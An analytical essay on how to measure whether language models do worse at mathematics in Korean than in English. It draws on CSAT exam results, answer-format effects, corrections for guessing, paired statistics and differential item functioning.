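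The score table in Pyeon and colleagues' paper doesn't support their statement that English prompts had "a clear advantage" in all conditions. Of the 14 models tested with images of the questions, seven scored higher with English instructions and six with Korean. With typed text and separate figures, five models scored higher with English and five with Korean.

They also suggest that smaller models benefit more from English. GPT-5-nano is a better example of this than the two they name, GPT-5-mini and Grok 4 Fast. With English instructions, GPT-5-nano gained between two and five questions in each of the three input formats, while GPT-5-mini gained one question in one format and nothing in the others. Grok 4 Fast did better with Korean instructions in all three.

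To separate the explanations, researchers could write the instructions in both Korean and English, each with and without a request to translate. They would still need an English version of the questions to measure a language gap. A translator could spend a month on it instead of two hours, as long as the researchers then tested models that had not changed since before the exam and turned off web search.

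### Text or image

The CSAT paper is a printed document with formulas, boxes and diagrams. Pyeon and colleagues gave the 14 models that accepted images three versions of it: typed text without the diagrams, a picture of each whole question, and typed text with the diagrams attached. Eight of the 46 questions had a diagram. These are the results with Korean instructions:

| Model | Text only | Image only | Text and figures |
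|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Codex | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.3% | 93.5% | 93.5% |
| GPT-5-nano | 89.1% | 67.4% | 89.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80.4% | 69.6% | 76.1% |
| Grok 4 | 97.8% | 52.2% | 95.7% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 95.7% | 37.0% | 97.8% |
| Average of 14 models | 83.5% | 73.8% | 84.2% |

GPT-5 Codex solved every question without the diagrams, since the text contained all the information it needed. For example, the question about the solid with triangular cross-sections begins "as in the figure", but its words and formula define the shape completely.

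Some models did much worse when they had to read the whole question from an image. Grok 4 answered 21 fewer questions correctly than with typed text, although it could evidently do the mathematics and read typed Korean. Five of the 14 models did better with images, so the study's claim that text gave better results for "nearly all models" is too strong.

Researchers could easily mistake an effect of input format for a language gap. If a laboratory gave Grok 4 a scanned Korean exam and a typed English exam of the same difficulty, the model might score 46 points lower in Korean, almost entirely because of the scan. A fair comparison needs the same format in both languages, preferably typed text.

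### Models built in Korea

Pyeon and colleagues left out models specialised for Korean because they included only leading AIME models that were available through a particular service. A month later, a team led by Kim Jongrak at Sogang University tested five Korean models against five foreign ones. The Asia Business Daily's *Korean AI Models Asked to Solve CSAT Math Problems* reports that the foreign models scored between 76 and 92 out of 100. Upstage's Solar Pro-2 scored 58, three other Korean models scored in the 20s, and the lightweight Llama Barco 8B scored 2.

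Only 20 of the 50 questions came from the CSAT, Korea's university entrance exam, and the researchers picked the hardest ones, so the results are not comparable to ordinary CSAT scores. Ten of the others came from Korean university exams, ten from Indian entrance exams, and ten from a graduate school entrance exam at the University of Tokyo. If each question counted equally, Solar Pro-2's score corresponds to 29 correct answers and Llama Barco's to one.

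The team had let the Korean models use Python, because without it they failed most of the problems. The Korean models also did worse on ten advanced problems the team chose from its own collection, scoring between 7.1 and 53.3, while the foreign models scored between 82.8 and 90. A general weakness in difficult mathematics fits these results better than trouble with Korean does.

The comparison also puts small models against some of the largest in the world. When CLOVA (2025), Naver's AI division, tested models on Korean national exams in several subjects, it got a different result, with the Korean model EXAONE-3.0-7.8B beating foreign models of similar size. Developers of small models may gain more from concentrating on Korean, because a small model has less capacity to learn many languages well.

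CLOVA's data include the error rates of 500,000 human candidates, which would be useful for studying language gaps. If nearly all candidates solve a question and a strong model fails it, researchers should check for a misread word or a garbled formula before attributing the failure to the model's mathematical ability.

The Sogang scores caused a dispute in the Korean industry. Lee's report, *The Truth Behind the Controversy Surrounding Ai-Powered "Failing" College Entrance Exams*, calls for standard evaluation criteria in its headline. Standard criteria would help, but comparing Korean and foreign models cannot by itself measure a language gap. A Korean model could trail GPT-5 by 50 points on a Korean exam without having a language gap, if it also trailed by 50 points in English.

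Results also depend on which model versions are tested. In October 2026, 서 (2026) reported in *'국산 vs 외산' 서울대 AI 한국어 능력 평가 결과 'GPT·클로드 판정승'* that GPT-5.5 scored highest in Korean-language mathematics on a Seoul National University benchmark, with 96.29%. The best Korean model, A.X 4.0 Light, scored 82.18%. But the Korean entries included older models such as EXAONE 4.0, and a newer model from its developer, LG, did far better on the CSAT the following month.

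### The 2027 paper

The next CSAT took place on 19 November 2026. Gu Yu-gyeom, of Soonchunhyang University's department of computer software engineering, ran models on nearly the whole exam and published the scores on an unofficial dashboard. *AI로 수능 풀었더니…GPT·제미나이 '만점', 한국 모델은* (이, 2026) gives the totals, which are out of 450 and combine Korean, mathematics, English, Korean history and 17 subjects in the social and natural sciences.

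A total near the maximum also sets a lower limit on the mathematics score, even if the report doesn't give that score separately. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 lost 0.7 points across the exam, so it can't have lost more than 0.7 points in mathematics.

| Model | Total out of 450 | Mathematics out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 450 | 100 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 450 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 449.3 | at least 99.3 |
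| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 438 | at least 88 |
| Qwen4 Max | 434.5 | at least 84.5 |
| K-EXAONE 2.5 | 414.7 | 100 |

LG's K-EXAONE 2.5, the highest-scoring Korean model, lost 35.3 points in total, but none in mathematics and only two in Korean. More than four fifths of the loss came from the social and natural sciences. Upstage's Solar Pro 4 scored 392.8 overall, and 이데일리's *“무료 AI도 수능 438점”…중국 AI 선전, 국산 업스테이지는 수학 97점* (2026) gives the company's mathematics score as 97. A single three-point mistake in the compulsory questions would produce that score.

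Gu used the developers' official interfaces and gave the models no search or calculator. The models received the questions as text, with pictures and graphs attached. They answered every elective, and Gu averaged the results to get a score comparable to a candidate's. Not all the models could read images, and their reasoning settings differed, so small differences between their scores mean little.

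A newspaper test used looser conditions. For Jung (2026), in *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math*, the models worked from the exam papers as PDF files:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No confirmed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, paid, high effort | 46 | 0 | 0 |
| Perplexity, free | 44 | 1 | 1 |
| ChatGPT, free | 32 | 2 | 12 |

According to its reply, Claude converted the PDF pages to images because the formulas came out as garbled text. It also used Python to check two probability questions by listing every possibility. Gu's rules would not have allowed the Python check and were also stricter about the input.

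Free ChatGPT scored 32 out of 46, but 12 of the 14 marks it lost were for answers it left unconfirmed. It got 94% of the 34 questions it committed to right. Perplexity left one question blank because it couldn't recover a graph from the file. Jung warns that the exercise was not a controlled ranking. The same caution applies to using it as evidence about Korean. Finding out whether the language affected the results would require giving the same free service a typed copy of the questions.

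### What full marks can hide

A perfect score on a new CSAT is strong evidence that a model can read formal mathematical Korean and solve school problems written in it. The model can't have memorised the exam, and the problems were written in Korean, so translation can't have affected the score. Some doubts about 2024 models, which solved well under half of HRM8K's Korean exam and contest problems, clearly don't apply to the best models of 2026.

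A perfect score on the 46 Korean questions doesn't show that these models have no language gap. A model that fails 1% of CSAT-style questions in English and 3% in Korean would still get all 46 Korean questions right about one time in four. Even a model that fails 6% in Korean would do so about one time in 17.

The exam also avoids some of the difficulties that Korean causes for models. Short answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model never has to write its answer in units of ten thousand (만). Since marks depend only on the final answer, a model could write all its working in English.

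Pyeon and colleagues, Gu, and Jung tested models only on the Korean questions, so their results don't measure a language gap. HRM8K has English versions of older CSAT questions, but models may have seen those questions in training. Translating a new exam into English would allow a language comparison on new questions.

One exam paper would still have too few questions to detect a small gap between languages. To distinguish failure rates of 1% and 3% reliably, a researcher using separate sets of problems would need about 760 in each language, the equivalent of 17 CSAT papers. Using the same problems in both languages could reduce that number, because the researcher could look directly at the questions that a model solves in only one. Harder new problems would help more, because they would leave the best models room to do worse in Korean.

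## Comparing scores across question formats

On the CSAT mathematics paper, 33 of the 46 questions are multiple choice with five options. GSM8K and MGSM give no options, so a model has to produce the number itself. Multiple choice can narrow the measured language gap because a model can guess correctly on questions it can't solve, and there are more of those in its weaker language.

### What guessing does to a gap

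Suppose that a model either knows the answer to a question or picks one of *k* options at random. If it knows a share *p* of the answers, then

score = *p* + (1 − *p*) / *k*

The last term represents lucky guesses. If the model knows a share *p* in English and *q* in Korean, subtracting one score from the other gives

observed gap = (1 − 1/*k*) × (*p* − *q*)

A test with five options therefore shows only 80% of the gap in knowledge, and a test with four options shows 75%. Rearranging the first formula gives the usual correction for guessing:

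*p* = (score − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*)

HRM8K includes both formats, with four-option questions from MMMLU and problems from GSM8K that require a numerical answer. On MMMLU, Qwen2.5-7B scored 50.00% with everything in Korean and 57.02% with everything in English. The correction lowers these scores to 33.3% and 42.7%, and widens the gap from 7.0 points to 9.4. The table gives corrected results for the other models that Ko and colleagues tested, except in two cases where the correction doesn't work.

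| Model | MMMLU, Korean | MMMLU, English | Gap in points | Corrected gap | GSM8K gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.5% | 45.5% | 27.0 | – | 37.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.0% | 57.0% | 7.0 | 9.4 | 14.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 69.8% | 70.0% | 0.2 | 0.3 | 4.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.4% | 23.8% | 13.4 | – | 35.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.0% | 42.3% | 9.4 | 12.5 | 22.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 57.9% | 70.4% | 12.6 | 16.7 | 14.7 |

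Based on the raw scores, Korean appears to hurt Llama-3.1-70B less on MMMLU than on GSM8K, but after the correction it appears to hurt the model more on MMMLU.

For most of the models, the GSM8K gap is still larger after the correction, but the format may not be the reason. The MMMLU questions come from abstract algebra, college mathematics and high-school mathematics, and professionals translated them. The GSM8K problems are short stories that GPT-4o translated, so they contain more Korean to misread and probably more translation errors. Chance also affects the comparison. Dividing the MMMLU gap by 0.75 enlarges its sampling error too, and the 5.6-point difference between Qwen2.5-7B's two gaps has a standard error of nearly 5 points.

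The ratio of error rates does not need to be corrected for guessing. Guessing gets the same fraction of unknown answers right in both languages, so its effect cancels out. Qwen2.5-7B made 1.16 times as many errors in Korean as in English on MMMLU, and 1.80 times as many on GSM8K.

The guessing formula doesn't fit the two smallest models. In Korean they scored below the 25% expected from random guessing, so the correction would produce a negative estimate of what they know. They probably often gave answers that couldn't be read as one of the options. Llama-3.2-1B did no better than guessing in English either, so its gap of 13.4 points may have more to do with following the answer format than with mathematics.

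### Why short answers were harder on the CSAT

The 24 models that Pyeon and colleagues tested on the 2026 CSAT averaged 91 on the five-option questions and 68 on the short-answer ones. A laboratory that compared a model's multiple-choice score in Korean with its short-answer score in English could easily conclude that the model was better at Korean.

Lucky guesses account for only about 2 of the 23 points in this difference. A model that solved 88.8% of the questions and guessed at random among five options on the rest would be expected to score about 91%.

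Difficulty explains more of the difference in scores. The models averaged between 93 and 97 on questions worth two or three points, but 71 on those worth four. Pyeon and colleagues overstate the case when they write that the four-point questions are "overwhelmingly short-answer". They count 23 four-point questions, but that would bring the total to 156 points instead of the 152 they report. The correct number is 19. If the exam followed its usual layout, these were nine of the 13 short-answer questions and ten of the 33 multiple-choice ones, so four-point questions still made up a larger share of the short-answer section.

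It is therefore fairer to compare the hard, four-point questions of each type. The published averages allow a rough estimate. If the models got about 95% on the four easier short-answer questions, they must have got about 56% on the nine hard ones and 85% on the ten hard multiple-choice questions. The difference is nearly 30 percentage points, of which guessing explains about 4.

Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of format, because four-point questions vary in difficulty. Questions 22 and 30, both short-answer, are usually among the hardest on the CSAT. To measure the effect of the answer options, researchers have to give a model the same questions with and without them.

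### The same question with and without options

*HARP* (Yue, Madaan and colleagues, 2024) compares the two formats on problems from American mathematics contests. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model of that year, solved 64.2% without answer options and about 80% with five options. If it had guessed at random on the problems it couldn't solve, it would have scored 64.2 + 35.8/5 = 71.4%, about 9 points less than it did with the options.

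Luck can't account for the extra points. The researchers shuffled the options into five different orders and counted only the problems that the model got right every time, which a random guesser would manage once in 3,125 attempts. The model still did better than it had without options. (They also treat three right answers out of five as significant at the 5% level, but a guesser would achieve that 5.8% of the time.)

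Answer options help a model in several ways. It can put each one into an equation to see which fits, or eliminate those that have the wrong sign or are far too large. If its own result isn't on the list, it can look for the mistake or just choose the nearest number. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that models chose the nearest number in tests with 670 problems in atmospheric science. Some replies stated that the calculated value was not among the options before picking the closest.

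After correcting for guessing, Ran and colleagues found that the models scored 20 to 39 points higher with answer options than when they had to write a program to compute the answer. Removing questions with faulty answer keys reduced the difference to between 12 and 27 points. The benefit varied enough between models to change which one scored higher. DeepSeek-V4-Flash beat GPT-5.5 by 8 points with options and trailed it by about 6 without them. Writing a program adds some difficulty of its own, though probably little for models this strong.

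Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, measured the benefit beyond guessing as

extra benefit = multiple-choice score − [1/*k* + (1 − 1/*k*) × free-answer score]

In one study of 27 models on 15 benchmarks, including GSM8K and MATH, large models gained most when they could reason after seeing the multiple-choice options. When models had to finish reasoning before the options appeared, their multiple-choice scores were a good guide to how they did without options.

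There is no reason to expect the extra benefit to be the same in both languages, so it may not cancel out of the language gap. For example, the model that misread a Korean problem about a candle answered 480 centimetres instead of 8. If the options had been 2, 4, 8 and 16, the absence of 480 would have been a strong hint to read the problem again. Correcting the misreading would then have narrowed the gap.

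Answer options can also widen the gap between languages. Suppose a model can solve 40% of a set of four-option questions in either language. On the rest, it can rule out two wrong options in English but none in Korean, and it guesses among those left. It would score 40 + 60/2 = 70% in English and 40 + 60/4 = 55% in Korean, a gap of 15 points, even though it can solve the same share of problems in both. The correction for guessing would widen this gap to 20 points.

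The wording of an answer option can also affect scores. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) turned 300 GSM8K problems into multiple-choice questions for GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. In one version, the correct choice was always the last of five options. The model scored 16.7% when that option read "Something else" and 32.3% when it read "None of the above". A Korean translator has several natural ways to write either phrase, and the choice could create or hide a gap between English and Korean scores.

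Free answers avoid these problems, but *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) notes in its review of earlier studies that they are harder to score. They are still the better choice for a Korean test with numeric answers, because researchers can check and repair answer extraction but can't easily tell how a model used a list of options.

### How precise is a measured gap?

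The 46 CSAT questions are worth 152 points, so a four-point question is worth 2.6 points on a 100-point scale. For a candidate, who takes only one elective, it is worth 4. If a model scored 5 points lower on the CSAT than on an English translation of it, two questions could account for the gap.

Parallel items allow a more precise comparison than two separate tests. These invented results for 200 problems show by how much:

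| | Right in Korean | Wrong in Korean |
|---|---|---|
| Right in English | 150 | 20 |
| Wrong in English | 8 | 22 |

The model scored 85% in English and 79% in Korean, a gap of 6 points. The 172 problems with the same result in both languages cancel out, and the gap comes from the other 28. If *n* is the number of problems, *b* the number solved only in English and *c* the number solved only in Korean, then

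gap = (*b* − *c*) / *n*

standard error = √[*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*] / *n*

The standard error is 2.6 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.9 to 11.1 points. Someone who knew only the two totals would have to treat them as results from separate sets of problems. The standard error would then be 3.8 points and the interval −1.5 to 13.5, which includes zero. Publishing the result for each problem takes no extra work and can settle whether there is a gap.

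The results on some of those 28 problems may be due to chance rather than language. If a model has a 50% chance of solving a problem in either language and tries it once in each, there is a 25% chance that it will solve it only in English. Models commonly solve a problem on some attempts and fail on others. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 57.3% of the *HARP* problems on a typical attempt, but Yue and colleagues found that it solved 85.7% at least once in 64 attempts.

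Researchers can reduce this noise by running each problem several times in each language and comparing the averages. If half of the variance in the invented example came from differences between runs, four runs per language would cut the standard error from 2.6 to 2.1 points. Even unlimited runs would leave it at 1.8, because the gap also depends on which 200 problems were chosen. Counting four runs of 200 problems as 800 independent results would make the gap look more certain than it is.

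### Ceilings and floors

The gap in points between two scores has to shrink as both approach 0% or 100%. In the next table, the odds of a right answer are always three times as high in English as in Korean, and only the difficulty changes. The last column assumes that the model picks at random among five options when it can't solve the problem.

| English | Korean | Gap, free answer | Gap, five options |
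|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 50% | 25 | 20 |
| 90% | 75% | 15 | 12 |
| 99% | 97.1% | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 3% | 1.0% | 2.0 | 1.6 |

A paired comparison doesn't help when a test is very easy or very hard for a model, because problems that the model solves in both languages, or in neither, don't show which language it does better in. Most questions on an easy test are of this kind.

The models that Pyeon and colleagues tested answered nearly all of the CSAT's two- and three-point questions correctly, so a language gap would have to show up mainly in the 19 four-point questions. For the best models, even those were too easy to show a gap. A test for such models needs problems that they solve roughly half to three quarters of the time.

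### Exams from different countries

Comparing a Korean exam with an American one avoids translation but introduces several other problems, starting with the syllabus. Calculus is part of the CSAT's compulsory section and also one of its electives. Yue and colleagues collected 5,409 American contest problems and set aside only six for requiring calculus. Calculus was also the models' weakest area on the 2026 CSAT, with an average of 77.7 compared with 84.7 in probability and statistics. A model could therefore do worse on the Korean exam because of the calculus.

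Scoring rules also differ. The CSAT gives harder questions more points, and some other exams penalise wrong answers or give points for blank ones, which changes whether guessing improves the expected score. A fair comparison would ignore the official points and count right answers to questions of the same format.

A time limit can affect models in arbitrary ways. When Pyeon and colleagues excluded answers given after 152 minutes, Qwen3-235B Thinking lost about 24 points for overrunning by 9 minutes, while GLM 4.6 lost about 3 for overrunning by 13. Results under a time limit also depend on the speed of the company's servers. A token limit is easier to reproduce but may put Korean at a disadvantage, as on HRM8K. Both exams need to allow the same access to calculators, Python and web search.

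Human results could help match the difficulty of two exams, but only if similar people took them. Many CSAT candidates have no special interest in mathematics, whereas contests attract pupils who enjoy it, so a question that 30% of contest entrants solve is probably harder than one that 30% of CSAT candidates solve. Pyeon and colleagues couldn't compare models with candidates because the official statistics for the 2026 exam were not yet available.

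International school surveys such as PISA avoid most of these difficulties by giving translated versions of the same questions in every country. Their organisers then have to check whether translation changed how hard each question is.

### Questions that behave differently in Korean

The standard check is called differential item functioning. A question shows it if two groups of test-takers with the same overall ability have different chances of answering correctly. The simplest version assumes that

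log-odds of a right answer = ability of the test-taker − difficulty of the question

For language models, the two groups are the same models working in English and in Korean. Suppose Korean halves the odds of a right answer on most problems, and models of a certain ability solve one problem 80% of the time in English, which is odds of 4 to 1. In Korean, the odds should be 2 to 1, or 67%. If these models solve it only 30% of the time, the problem is much harder in Korean than expected from the general gap, and someone should check the translation for an error such as "round up" in place of "round to the nearest".

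Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, applied this method to MGSM, using replies from 102 models with fewer than 20 billion parameters. To set the general gap for each language, they used as anchors the 63 problems whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages. With that gap removed, an average of 48.3% of the other 187 problems were significantly harder or easier than in English. The average shift across the 187 was 1.14 on the log-odds scale, enough to turn a 50% chance of a right answer into 24% or 76%.

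The figure of 48.3% covers only the less stable problems, because Dhar and colleagues used the most stable ones as anchors and tested the rest. If none of the anchors shifted, the share among all 250 problems would be about 36%. The figure also depends on a formula that assumes every problem separates strong models from weak ones equally sharply, but Dhar and colleagues found that a version without this assumption fitted all their data better. If problems differ in this respect, a general weakness in a language will lower scores on some problems more than on others, even if every translation is perfect. This may partly explain why Swahili and Telugu had the highest rates, at 63% each.

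They also analysed a translated general-knowledge test and concluded that scientific subjects are more stable across languages. The questions' difficulty ranking was more stable in these subjects. But science, technology and mathematics also had the largest share of significantly shifted questions, at 45.1% compared with 23.5% in the humanities, so questions with mathematical content can evidently still change in translation.

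A flagged question may still belong in the test. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025) examined 42,180 questions from American state tests in English and mathematics and found that many of the words linked to such differences belonged to topics the test was meant to cover. In Korean, a problem with prices in units of ten thousand (만) might be harder because models handle such numbers badly. Deleting it would then remove part of the language gap from the test.

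The method also misses any fault that affects all questions equally. If the marking software lost one Korean answer in ten at random, the loss would become part of the general gap. The method works best for choosing which translations to reread.

Dhar and colleagues did not include Korean, and the six models that Ko and colleagues tested on HRM8K are far too few for this kind of analysis. But running about 100 small models on two benchmarks took only about 280 hours on a single graphics processor, so a Korean study would not need much computing time.

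### Crossing language and format

Ko and colleagues varied the language but gave each problem in only one format, while Yue and colleagues varied the format of contest problems written in English. Combining the two designs would separate the effects. Each problem would appear in four versions: English and Korean, each with and without options. The results might look like this invented example:

| | Free answer | Five options, if the model only guesses | Five options, observed |
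|---|---|---|---|
| English | 80% | 84% | 88% |
| Korean | 70% | 76% | 84% |
| Gap in points | 10 | 8 | 4 |

The gap is 6 points smaller when the questions include answer options. Guessing accounts for 2 of these points. The other 4 arise because the options help the model more in Korean, where they add 8 points beyond guessing, compared with 4 in the other language. A researcher who had only the multiple-choice scores and applied the usual correction for guessing would estimate the gap at 5 points, half its true size.

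Adding options to problems with numeric answers is easier than removing them from multiple-choice questions. Some multiple-choice questions, such as those that begin "Which of the following", make no sense without their options and have to be discarded. Yue and colleagues found 313 such questions in their collection. Numeric options also need no translation, so both languages can use the same list.

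The wrong options in a multiple-choice version should include common wrong answers in both Korean and English. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) used an existing multiple-choice version of MATH to show that standard multiple choice agrees poorly with direct marking of free answers to the same problems. Raman and colleagues report that the wrong options in this version of MATH include incorrect answers from 60 open models. If those models were answering in English, a mistake that comes from misreading Korean, such as 480 centimetres for the candle, would rarely be among the options, and a model that made the mistake could use the missing option as a clue that its answer was wrong.

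Researchers should give the model each version several times, in separate conversations, with the options in a different order each time. Measuring how much the gap changes between formats takes about twice as many problems as measuring one gap with the same precision, because both gaps contribute error. HRM8K already has 2,885 MATH problems in both languages, which is more than enough to start with once a bilingual reviewer has checked the translations.
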